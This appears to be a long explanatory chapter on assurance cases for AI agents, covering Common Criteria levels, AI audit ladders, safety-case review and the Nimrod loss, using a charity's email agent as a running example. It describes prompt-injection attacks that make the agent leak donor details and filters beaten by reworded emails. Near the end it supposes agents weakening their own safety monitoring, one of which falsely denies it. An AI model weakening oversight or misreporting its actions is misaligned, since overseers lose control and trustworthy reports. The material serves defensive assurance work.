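A team rarely has time to investigate every defeater at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that challenge the reasoning, because these can invalidate the whole argument. They would then investigate those that would force the largest changes to the system. For example, if rewritten emails get past the charity's filter, staff may have to approve every reply, and any time spent refining the filter tests would be wasted.

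They rank the rest with a score. $P$ is the probability that the doubt is right, $I$ is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if somebody refuted it, and $E$ is the effort of finding out, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the weights that a team can attach to each, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{P + I}{E}$$

Barrett and colleagues apply this to two doubts about their cyber-misuse case, using made-up values. The first, that a new kind of attack could go undetected for weeks, scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The second, that managers under commercial pressure might not switch the model off, scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The team would therefore investigate detection first.

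The order is plausible, but adding $P$ and $I$ is a mistake. A doubt that is 90% likely to be right but has no effect on the top claim would score 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for the same effort as the first one, and would go to the top of the list. Barrett and colleagues notice that their values for $I$ are about ten times smaller than those for $P$, and they advise teams to test how sensitive the result is to the weights. Multiplying $P$ and $I$ would fix the problem, because a doubt with no effect would then score zero.

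For a claim that contains a failure rate, the most useful measure of effect is how far the rate would rise if the doubt proved right:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance that the doubt is right} \times \text{rise in the failure rate}}{\text{days of work}}$$

The charity has three open defeaters against its new claim of at most 1 in 20 (the estimates are invented):

| Open defeater | Chance that it is right | Failure rate if it is | Work needed |
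|---|---|---|---|
| The charity is running a different version | 2% | Unknown, so there is no claim left | Ten minutes |
| Attackers who rewrite failed emails do better | 60% | Perhaps 1 in 5 | Five days |
| The leak checker misses up to 14% of leaks | 5% | About 1 in 17 | One day |

The version check comes first because it takes ten minutes and the whole claim depends on it. Testing with rewritten emails comes next. It has a 60% chance of raising the rate by 15 percentage points, an expected increase of 1.8 points per day of work. The figure for the leak checker is only 0.04, so it can wait, even though it would take much less time.

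These scores treat each defeater separately, a limit that Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge in their own scores. But one piece of work can help settle several doubts. If the charity's testers rewrite their failed emails in several languages, they will also find out whether the dissenting tester was right about D7.

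## What an evaluation level says and does not say

A rival supplier may offer the charity's trustees a certificate with an evaluation level on it, which is much simpler to read than a list of open defeaters. An evaluation level is a grade for how deeply and how independently somebody examined a system. Buyers easily mistake it for a grade of the system itself, especially in computer security, where graded evaluations have existed for decades.

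### The Common Criteria

The best-known grades come from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products such as smartcards, firewalls and printers. A specialist laboratory examines the product, and a certification body issues the certificate.

As atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains, the laboratory checks the product against the requirements in its security target, a document written for that product. It doesn't try to find out whether the product is secure in general. The security target sets out the threats, the assumptions about where the product will run, and the security functions that the vendor claims. The target of evaluation is whatever the laboratory examines, which may be only part of what the vendor sells. A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product, and a vendor can adopt it in a security target.

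The security target also names an evaluation assurance level, or EAL. ISO (2022) defines these levels as fixed packages of assurance requirements, which determine what the developer must supply and what the evaluator must do. Each level keeps the work of the one below and adds to it, roughly as follows:

| Level | What it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The evaluator tests the product against a description of its interfaces | Basic |
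| EAL2 | The developer supplies an outline design and its own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Tests cover more of the design, and the evaluator checks how the developer protects its development work | Basic |
| EAL4 | The evaluator examines source code and a detailed design | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | The developer describes the design in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | The developer supplies a mathematical model of the security rules and maps the whole design to the code | High |
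| EAL7 | The developer describes the design mathematically, and the evaluator repeats every developer test | High |

Most of this concerns how the product is examined. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) points out that higher levels make the evaluation more rigorous, whatever security functions the vendor claims. The last column does concern the product's strength, since a product fails at EAL6 if the laboratory finds an attack that a "High" attacker could carry out. But this test covers only the functions the vendor listed, under the assumptions the vendor wrote down.

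A vendor can therefore earn a high level by choosing a narrow target. Suppose the rival supplier submits only the short program that releases at most one donor's record per email. The security target covers only that function and assumes that every reply goes through the program. Engineers might well prove such a short program correct, so it could reach EAL7. If an attacker then sends an email with a hidden instruction and the agent replies with a stranger's address, the program has still worked as specified, because it released only one record. The certificate is accurate, but it doesn't cover the failure that worries the charity. The trustees would have learned far more from an EAL2 evaluation of the whole agent, with "no donor's details go to anyone else" among its claims.

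Protection profiles make this harder because somebody other than the vendor chooses the requirements, but a vendor can get a certificate without a profile. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists an authentication product from OpenText at EAL3 with no protection profile. It also lists two 2026 certificates for office printers at EAL2, one with a protection profile and one without. A buyer would have to read both security targets to find out whether the two printer evaluations are equivalent, because matching levels don't establish that.

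### How evaluators grade an attacker

The attacker grades come from a vulnerability analysis. *CEM:2022* (2022), Common Criteria's methodology for evaluators, sets out the steps. The evaluator searches public sources and the design documents for possible weaknesses, writes a repeatable penetration test for each plausible one, runs the tests and records the results. The search gets more thorough at higher levels. At EAL1 to EAL3, evaluators need only the kind of knowledge found in security mailing lists and bulletins. From EAL4, they also search conference papers and university theses. From EAL5, they must also plan the search and cover all the design evidence instead of a sample.

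If a weakness is real, the evaluator works out the attack potential, a score for the effort the attack needs. At EAL5 the product fails if an attacker with less than High potential could exploit any weakness. A weakness that only an attacker with High potential could exploit doesn't prevent a pass. The evaluator reports it as a "residual vulnerability", so a certified product may have weaknesses that its evaluators know about.

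The score has five factors. Suppose someone with no special training spends two days writing emails to the charity's agent, and one email makes it reveal a donor's details. The points below follow the methodology's table, which GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) compares with the smartcard table.

| Factor | Most points possible | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 19 | Two days | 1 |
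| Expertise | 8 | None | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 11 | What the charity's website says | 0 |
| Opportunity | 10 | Anyone can send emails, with little risk | 0 |
| Equipment | 9 | A laptop and an email account | 0 |
| Total | 57 | | 1 |

An attack that scores below 10 points is Basic. Every level from EAL1 up requires resistance to Basic attackers, so this one email would fail the agent at any level if the security target claimed to prevent such leaks.

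The Common Criteria methodology warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. For AI agents, evaluators probably need to score finding an attack separately from using it, as smartcard evaluators already do. Suppose experts in several fields work for more than six months to find a wording that beats a filter. Their attack scores 19 for time and 8 for expertise. The total is 27, and 25 or more counts as "beyond High", so the filter would pass even the strictest evaluation. If the experts then post the wording online, the next attacker can copy it in a minute, and the score drops to almost nothing. GlobalPlatform also describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic", and a prompt injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands.

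The methodology partly allows for change. When a laboratory evaluates a product built from parts that others have already evaluated, it must re-examine an old weakness if exploiting it has become much easier. It also checks whether the reason for dismissing a weakness still holds. The methodology gives the example of a service that was off when the part was evaluated but is on in the finished product. An agent needs the same check when a supplier tested it without attachments and a customer turns attachments on.

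### "Resistant" when a control sometimes fails

Security evaluators have experience with mechanisms that can fail by chance, such as passwords, which an attacker might guess. Under the methodology, they should assume the worst case, such as the weakest password the rules allow, and independently check any claim about how many guesses per minute the product accepts. They may also extrapolate from a first test to show that an attack would probably succeed after a given number of attempts.

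A thief who has three tries at a four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Calling the PIN "resistant" means that this chance is acceptably small. We can support that claim because we know the chance per guess from the design, and the card enforces the limit on guesses.

The same reasoning gives "resistant" a usable meaning for a classifier. Let $p$ be the chance that one attack works and $q$ the largest overall chance of success that the firm will accept. If attempts are independent, the attacker can have at most $k$ of them, where

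$$1-(1-p)^k \le q \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $q$ at 5%, the charity could allow 51 attack emails if 1 in 1,000 works and five if 1 in 100 works. It currently claims that at most 1 in 20 works, so it could allow only one.

But a classifier has neither of the PIN's advantages. Nobody can calculate $p$ from the design, and $p$ rises when the attacker finds a better wording, whereas a thief can only guess a well-chosen PIN. The charity could block a sender after the filter catches five attacks, but the attacker can switch to a new email address for free. An author who wants to write "resistant to a Basic attacker" should therefore state the number of attempts, what enforces that number and the remaining chance of success. If nothing enforces a limit, it is better to leave out "resistant".

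Pass-or-fail evaluation also encourages vendors to leave fallible defences out of their claims. If a vendor claims in the security target that the agent never obeys an injected instruction, one successful email in 300 refutes the claim. The vendor's easiest solution is to drop the classifier from the claimed functions and certify only the parts that never fail, which leaves the riskiest part of the agent outside the evaluation.

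### Levels that do contain a failure rate

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems use a different kind of level. The safety integrity levels, or SILs, in the international standard IEC 61508 carry target failure rates:

| Level | Chance of failure each time it is needed, if that is at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it is needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
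| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The right-hand column applies to the shop's refund classifier because the classifier is used so often. It gets 40 improper requests a day and misses 5% of them, which is two a day, or one every 12 hours. That is more than 8,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. In the middle column, a 5% miss rate would count as SIL 1, but that column is meant for devices that are rarely needed, such as a relief valve. A valve that is needed once a year and fails 5% of the time will fail about once in 20 years.

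Even the right column would be misleading, because the bands deal mainly with random hardware failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, and they add up such rates across a system. For design faults and software, the standard mostly prescribes careful development methods instead of requiring a measured rate. A classifier's misses are more like design faults. Nothing in it has worn out when it misses an attack, and it may well miss the same attack again. But the prescribed methods are of limited help, because nobody can review a trained model's weights as they would review a program's design.

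An author can still put a number in the claim, but it should be the measured rate for the inputs tested, without a SIL attached.

### Three recent ladders for AI

Several groups have proposed levels for AI since the start of 2026. These levels grade an examination, whereas Yin's Verification Autonomy Levels grade a control. Depending on the proposal, the examination covers a company, a deployed agent or a released piece of software.

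Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. They describe the paper's cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of a model through its ordinary interface and a few internal documents | In three weeks of tests, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
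| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, safety cases, decision records and staff | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | Computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
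| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. AAL-2 can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results, but it relies on the company not actively deceiving anyone. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined effort to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 with heavy investment.

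They also write that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So "AAL-3" reported without the auditor's conclusion is not a recommendation.

They want audits to cover whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An audit of a company's main product might show that it is well controlled, even though an internal tool has much broader permissions. Similarly, an AAL-2 audit of the developer whose model the charity uses would not cover the charity's own instructions, passwords and email filter.

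The Agent Reliability Profile from Hsu and colleagues is closer to what the charity needs, because it covers one deployed agent and its operating boundary. It has three levels:

- Asserted (Level 1): software compiles the owner's documents and settings into a profile, and a named person signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- Validated (Level 2): the owner tests the agent in its own environment.
- Verified (Level 3): a qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests there and signs the report.

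Moving from Asserted to Validated adds evidence, while moving from Validated to Verified changes only who produces it. A firm with excellent testers could learn more at Level 2 than another firm learns at Level 3, although outsiders have less reason to trust the Level 2 result.

Each part of the operating boundary (autonomy tier, setting, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the headline is the lowest:

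$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T,\ L_O,\ L_A,\ L_C\}$$

Suppose an assessor has verified a bank agent's setting, actions and controls, but the bank has only asserted that people check each approval properly. The first three parts are at Level 3 and the fourth is at Level 1. The headline is the lowest of the four, Level 1, because an average of 2.5 would hide the weakest evidence. An agent at Level 1 on all four parts would get the same headline, so the profile also lists the level of each part.

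Hsu and colleagues exclude comparisons between firms from this scale. An independent assessor can run agents from several firms in a shared test environment and record the results under a separate flag. This makes the agents comparable, but it adds no assurance about how any of them behaves in its owner's systems.

### When the level depends on what the judges saw

AgentStripes grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. It covers 40 capabilities, such as stopping endless runs and keeping passwords out of the code. Language models rate each capability from 0 to 3, and the strength of the evidence gets a separate grade, from documentation, the weakest, to independent testing, the strongest. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into stripes.

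Naik and colleagues tried this on 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. Without evidence from running an agent, the rules allow at most two stripes. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. Those files were always in the release, but each judge received a selection of at most 90,000 characters.

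The level depended heavily on that selection of files. When a new panel judged the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, of 22 agents, the panel had changed and the selection of files had mostly changed too. Only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The two panels still mostly agreed on the capabilities they both rated. More than half of the differences arose because one panel could rate a capability and the other couldn't.

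The levels also depended on the scoring rules. A less strict safety requirement would have changed 13 of the 30 levels. Naik and colleagues also changed how they treated missing evidence after seeing their first results, which moved nine agents from one stripe to zero although no one had found a new fault in them. They developed the model themselves, had no human raters and used judges from one model family, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. They deserve credit for measuring how consistently their model assigned levels, since they found no such measurement in the other maturity and governance models for agents they examined. Readers of any evaluation need to know what the examiners saw and who selected it.

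An agent could earn seven stripes, the highest level, even if one in ten injection attacks on it succeeded. To show that an agent keeps untrusted text apart from instructions, the specification requires at least 20 injection cases, each run at least five times, with no harmful action in any run. If the minimum 100 runs were independent, passing would put the attack success rate at no more than 3% with 95% confidence. If the five runs of each case always had the same result, the bound would be 14%.

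The scoring also mixes quality and evidence. A capability's credit is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by a factor for the evidence. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns $1 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, slightly more than an adequate one that judges found in the code, which earns $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.47$. Naik and colleagues publish the two profiles separately for this reason, and state that nobody should use a level as a certificate or to accept an agent for deployment.

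### Official certification of AI agents

The official schemes are still working out how to evaluate AI. In March 2026, a liaison statement from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) listed nine technical communities that develop specifications for products such as printers, databases and biometric systems. None covered AI, which the statement mentioned only as a possible subject for a new group.

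Standards work has begun, though. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* gives 3 February 2026 as the start date of ISO/IEC 26160, a project on evaluating AI functions under the Common Criteria. ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working-group draft. The project will give evaluators notes on applying the existing requirements to AI, and it considers new AI-specific security requirements. The CCUF statement also mentions a separate project on applying attack potential to deep learning, which might resolve some of the scoring problems described above.

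The European Union has its own scheme, EUCC, under a 2024 regulation. It is based on the Common Criteria, so a European certificate raises the same questions about the target and the claimed functions. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) describes an amendment to the scheme's rules on which version of the standards applies and on the accreditation of laboratories and certification bodies.

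A vendor may still be able to certify a product that contains an agent, because a security target doesn't need a protection profile. The vendor would then have to decide what to claim about the AI without a finished standard, and a narrow target would be the easy choice. If a supplier mentions a certificate, the charity can follow the advice in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, which is to get a copy, check it against the international list of certified products and not rely on it alone when assessing risk. The charity should also read the security target to see whether the agent's model and filter are inside the target of evaluation.

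### Four entries instead of one level

An evaluation report should give four facts separately: how deep the examination went, who did it, what failure rate they measured, and how much effort the attackers put in. It can describe the attackers' effort using the five factors of the Common Criteria, but listing the factors is more informative than adding up the points, because a month of work by an amateur and a day by an expert are different threats even if their scores are close.

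Suppose two charities use donor agents from different suppliers, and the same assessor tests both agents in the same way. Before the tests, one charity set its maximum leak rate at 2% and the other at 15%, and each agent met its limit. A scale that grades only the examination and checks results against the owner's limit gives both agents the same level.

| Entry | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
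| Depth of examination | Three weeks in the charity's own system, with access to settings and logs but not to the filter's code | The same |
| Independence of the examiner | An outside firm with no ties to the supplier, paid by the charity | The same |
| Measured rate | 0 of 300 attack emails worked; at most 1% with 95% confidence | 30 of 300 worked, or 10%; at most 13% with 95% confidence |
| Attacker effort tested | Two experienced testers, four days, public information, ordinary laptops, 300 different ideas, no rewriting of failed emails | The same |

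If attempts are independent, someone who sends ten such emails has at most about a 10% chance of getting a donor's details from Agent A, and about a 65% chance of getting them from Agent B.

The last entry can matter as much as the rate, because a stronger attacker can overturn a good result, as Gray Swan's did in Anthropic's coding test. Neither agent in the table has faced an attacker who rewrites an email after it fails, so the charity that chose Agent A still can't claim that the agent would resist one.

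## Reviewing the argument and keeping it current

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead. They start from the claim that it is acceptable and look for supporting evidence, so they can easily overlook evidence against the claim. This confirmation bias can reduce a safety case to a formality, as happened with a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Fuel then leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage and caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the loss.

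The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard had both labels, so the file already showed that it was unresolved, but BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the job. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

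Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be, auditors checked the process and ignored the content, and the finished documents sat on shelves. A former railway inspector had told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

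Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving crews and maintainers a major role. For the charity, the last of these would mean involving the staff who answer donors' emails, since they know what odd requests arrive.

Nancy Leveson (2014), a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a discussion titled *NYTimes* on a safety engineers' mailing list that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors and also need to understand every kind of argument an applicant might make. A European regulator told her that he relied on applicants' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex to understand. When she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

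Leveson also doubted that governments would pay for enough reviewers. Britain had about one inspector for each offshore oil rig, and Norway had about 100 for 105 installations, but the United States had about 60 for 3,500. She preferred detailed rules based on past accidents, as in civil aviation. Her argument is strong for aircraft, but AI agents have a much shorter history on which to base such rules.

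### Whether challenge and independence help

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, replies that the remedy is a better process for writing them. The author states a claim and breaks it into subclaims. Before the author develops the next level, the team looks for challenges to that step, decides how to address them, and does so. Independent reviewers examine the result, and somebody monitors and updates the safety case once the system is in use.

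The method's main advantage is that reviewers can challenge the first few claims while the design can still change, instead of waiting for a finished case, when a challenge threatens a launch date. But Hawkins illustrates the method with a simple example, an insulin pump, which doesn't show that teams using the method miss fewer hazards.

There is little evidence for safety cases in general, either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work on safety cases, concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor and that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. They add that most safety activities lack evidence of their value because their effects are very hard to measure. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of the bias.

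Independence isn't enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* notes. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry criticised QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence for failing to ask "some intelligent questions". Structured challenge and independent review are sensible precautions, but nobody should claim a measured benefit for either.

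### The dispute over AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues now make the same argument about AI. They object that developers mostly use safety cases to justify a release after the fact. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and argues that the model is safe to deploy. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. They want an AI safety case to record the equivalent decisions: what went into the training data, what the developer did about each hazard, what risk remained and who accepted it. Without that record, they fear "paper safety", where the case merely rubber-stamps a decision.

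Greenblatt, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, objects to making safety cases the main focus of transparency. He thinks asking researchers to write one harms their reasoning, because it makes them argue that a model is safe. He also expects a company without a good case would go ahead anyway, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible. He would prefer a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Outsiders with no financial ties to the company would review it.

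Greenblatt agrees that developers bear the burden of proof and should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. He would accept a safety case inside the risk report, with a critique beside it, and he admits that companies could pressure the people who write risk reports too. He also gives the best argument against his own view, which is that when evidence is scarce, "there's no compelling evidence for risks" sounds like permission to continue, while "the company can't argue for safety" sounds like a reason to stop.

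Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the AI work uses rigorous tests and has helped people think about the risks of deployment. They also accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may not suit AI. In one of the founding papers on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues said they were concentrating on deployment decisions, but suggested that their framework could also cover decisions about whether to continue training.

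A firm that deploys an agent can follow both critics by starting the record when design begins and giving evidence against the claim as much space as evidence for it. A longer record won't prevent confirmation bias by itself, though, since 30 years of flying reassured the Nimrod's team.

### A procedure for reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, explain how reviews become superficial. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to dig out the argument before they can criticise it, and some end up commenting on the presentation instead. In one standard four-stage method, criticism of the argument comes last, after two rounds of checks on how the authors have written it down. A reviewer with only a day or two should get to the criticism much sooner:

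1. Compare the scope with the running system. Ask for the actual settings, permissions and logs, because a document only describes what somebody intended. Hsu and colleagues label each entry in their profiles by its source, such as a measurement, the deployed configuration, a signed document or the owner's word. In one of their examples, the policy says that an agent has read-only access but its credential lets it write. Entries that depend on the owner's word deserve the most attention.

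2. Trace the weakest inference down to its evidence. The charity's 78% confidence in its original claim depended on other charities' records. A reviewer who asks for those records might find that they list only leaks that a donor complained about. Most donors would never learn of a leak, so the records would support much less confidence than the author assumed.

3. Recompute one important number. The charity's record of foreign-language attacks reports 4 successes in 200 emails and an upper bound of 4.5%. The arithmetic is right, but the emails were in ten languages and an attacker can choose the weakest one. If the testers sent 20 in each language, even a language with no successes has an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9%. Supporting "at most 1 in 20" for one language would take 59 clean tests in that language.

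4. Look for missing defeaters. Write a list of doubts before reading the author's list, which would otherwise steer the search. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, asks for a section called "Risks Not Considered" that gives the reason for each omission. Any case could include one.

5. Write down dissent. Use the dissenter's own words, say what evidence would settle the disagreement, and keep the entry even if the decision goes the other way. The charity's defeater record already has a line for this.

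Two reviewers who make separate lists can also estimate how many doubts they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ doubts, and $m$ of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer lists 12 doubts, the other lists 10, and 6 doubts appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20, and the reviewers have found 16, so about four remain. The real number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious doubts. The estimate helps reviewers decide whether to keep looking, but it doesn't measure how serious the missing doubts are.

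### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues also tested whether language models can review assurance cases. They turned standard review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and gave four models cases from healthcare, cars and computing. Most of the models wrote fairly good reviews. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a similar finding by Odu and colleagues, who judged such models' output "relatively good" but not enough to certify a critical system without human involvement.

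All four models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The larger problem is that Yu and colleagues scored each review for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all three while missing the worst flaw in the case.

A firm can measure how well a model reviews an assurance case by planting known flaws in a copy. It might change a version number, delete an assumption or swap an upper bound for an average. If the model finds all ten of ten planted flaws, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the model finds at least 74% of flaws like those. A reviewing model from the same family as the model that wrote the case may share its blind spots, as AI judges do when they check an agent's actions.

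### When a claim lapses

A review covers the system as it was on a particular day. Hsu and colleagues therefore give each profile a validity period and a list of changes that end it early. The list is machine-readable, so software can compare it with the running system. The charity's list might look like this:

| Change | Example | Why the old evidence no longer covers it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind version 14 | The testers attacked a different model |
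| New tool | The agent can open attachments | Nobody has tested instructions hidden in attachments |
| New credential | The agent's password lets it edit donor records | A successful attack can do more damage |
| New delegation path | The agent can pass tasks to the finance team's agent | An attacker may be able to reach the second agent through the first |
| Weakened control | Staff switch off the language detector because it delays emails | The measured failure rate depended on the detector |

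Some changes need only a partial retest, and others, such as a new email signature, probably need none. The author should decide in advance how much retesting each kind of change needs, because once a useful new tool is ready, people will want to classify it as a minor change.

Suppose the supplier changes the model and the charity runs a quick retest with 30 attack emails based on different ideas, none of which works. A test of this size would reveal a large drop in resistance, but the result only supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the attack success rate. That is too high to restore the claim of "at most 1 in 20".

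Agents that share a platform need extra care. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a material change to the platform voids the platform's claim and the claims of every agent that relies on it. One update could therefore void hundreds of claims at once, so Hsu and colleagues want platforms to track which agents depend on which components.

They also mention a stricter option, revoking a profile after a set number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh information. If everyone is too busy to check, the claim then lapses instead of going out of date unnoticed.

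### Permissions that follow the evidence

Even when a claim has lapsed, the agent usually keeps working with the same permissions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes linking the two. The owner sets a ceiling on what an agent may ever do. Within that ceiling, its permissions depend on which assurance claims currently have support. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

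$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The charity's 300 test emails could still be valid evidence about version 14 after the supplier releases version 15, but they would no longer apply to the running system. The charity's software could then let the agent draft replies but leave the sending to staff. If new tests went well, the agent would get its permission back.

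Permissions can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, engineers have evaluated a trading agent for ordinary market conditions. That evidence no longer applies during a severe disruption, so the system lowers the agent's trading limits, requires human approval or allows only recommendations.

Permissions can also change while an approved order is waiting in a queue. Suppose the system approves an order under permission set 41, and new evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, creating set 42. Without a further check, the old order would still go through. Shajari's design checks the set number again just before the order takes effect and rejects the order if the set is out of date.

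Shajari tested this with a simulated broker and claims to have evidence from only one domain. The design also depends on someone declaring what each claim relies on. If nobody recorded that the charity's claim depends on the language detector, switching the detector off would leave the agent's permissions unchanged. And a firm whose agent loses permissions after bad results has a reason not to look for them, so people who don't need the agent to work should collect the evidence.

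### Revising a failure rate from use

Once an agent is in use, its owner can compare the claimed failure rate with the actual rate. The monitor's log records only the failures the monitor catches, so somebody also has to audit a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag.

The shop, for example, expected two improper refunds a day to get past its classifier. In the first month (all figures are invented), its refund agent pays 1,600 refunds. A monitor later flags 50 of them, and staff find that 30 of the 50 were improper. That is one a day, so the manager wants to halve the rate in the claim.

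Staff then check 200 of the 1,550 unflagged refunds, chosen at random, and find 8 improper ones. If $c$ is the number of confirmed failures among the flagged cases, $U$ the number of unflagged cases, and $x$ the number of failures in an audit of $m$ of them, the estimated total is

$$c + U \times \frac{x}{m} = 30 + 1{,}550 \times \frac{8}{200} = 92$$

The classifier is therefore letting through about three improper refunds a day, and the monitor is catching only a third of those. With refunds of up to $200 each, the expected loss rises from $400 to about $600 a day. The audit's 95% interval is 1.7% to 7.7%, which gives a total of 57 to 150 improper refunds, or roughly two to five a day. The original claim might still be true, but the shop has no grounds for halving the rate, and its best estimate is now three a day.

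The sample must be random. If staff pick refunds that look suspicious, they will find more failures than average, and the formula will overstate the total. Auditors also miss some failures, so the true total may be higher than the estimate.

Random audits work less well for rare failures. If the charity audits 500 unflagged replies and finds no leaks, up to 0.6% of all such replies could still contain one. It would learn more about its monitor by sending test attacks through the live system and counting how many of the successful ones the monitor flags.

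A firm should raise a claimed failure rate as soon as the field data justify it, but be slower to lower it, because a month without failures may only mean that no capable attacker has tried yet.

### Turning an incident into a defeater

Incidents at other firms can also change an assurance case. Suppose an AI developer reports two incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, and the developer cannot explain either incident.

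An author at another firm can record the doubt without knowing the explanation. The author first removes the details that apply only to the developer's system, then writes the rest as a doubt about the firm's own claim: "While following an ordinary instruction, our agent may weaken the monitor that this claim relies on." The doubt stays open until somebody checks whether the agent can reach the monitor's settings. If it can, the firm should move the settings somewhere the agent has no credentials for, so that the claim relies on an enforced limit rather than on how the agent is expected to behave.

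The author also has to recheck earlier evidence. If the agent could have changed the monitor at any time, last month's count of failures may be too low, and that count may be part of the evidence for the current rate. The false denial is a separate defeater for any evidence that consists of an agent's own account of what it did. We can't estimate a failure rate from either incident, because outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents had carried out or how many similar cases nobody noticed.

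## A worked argument for one coding agent

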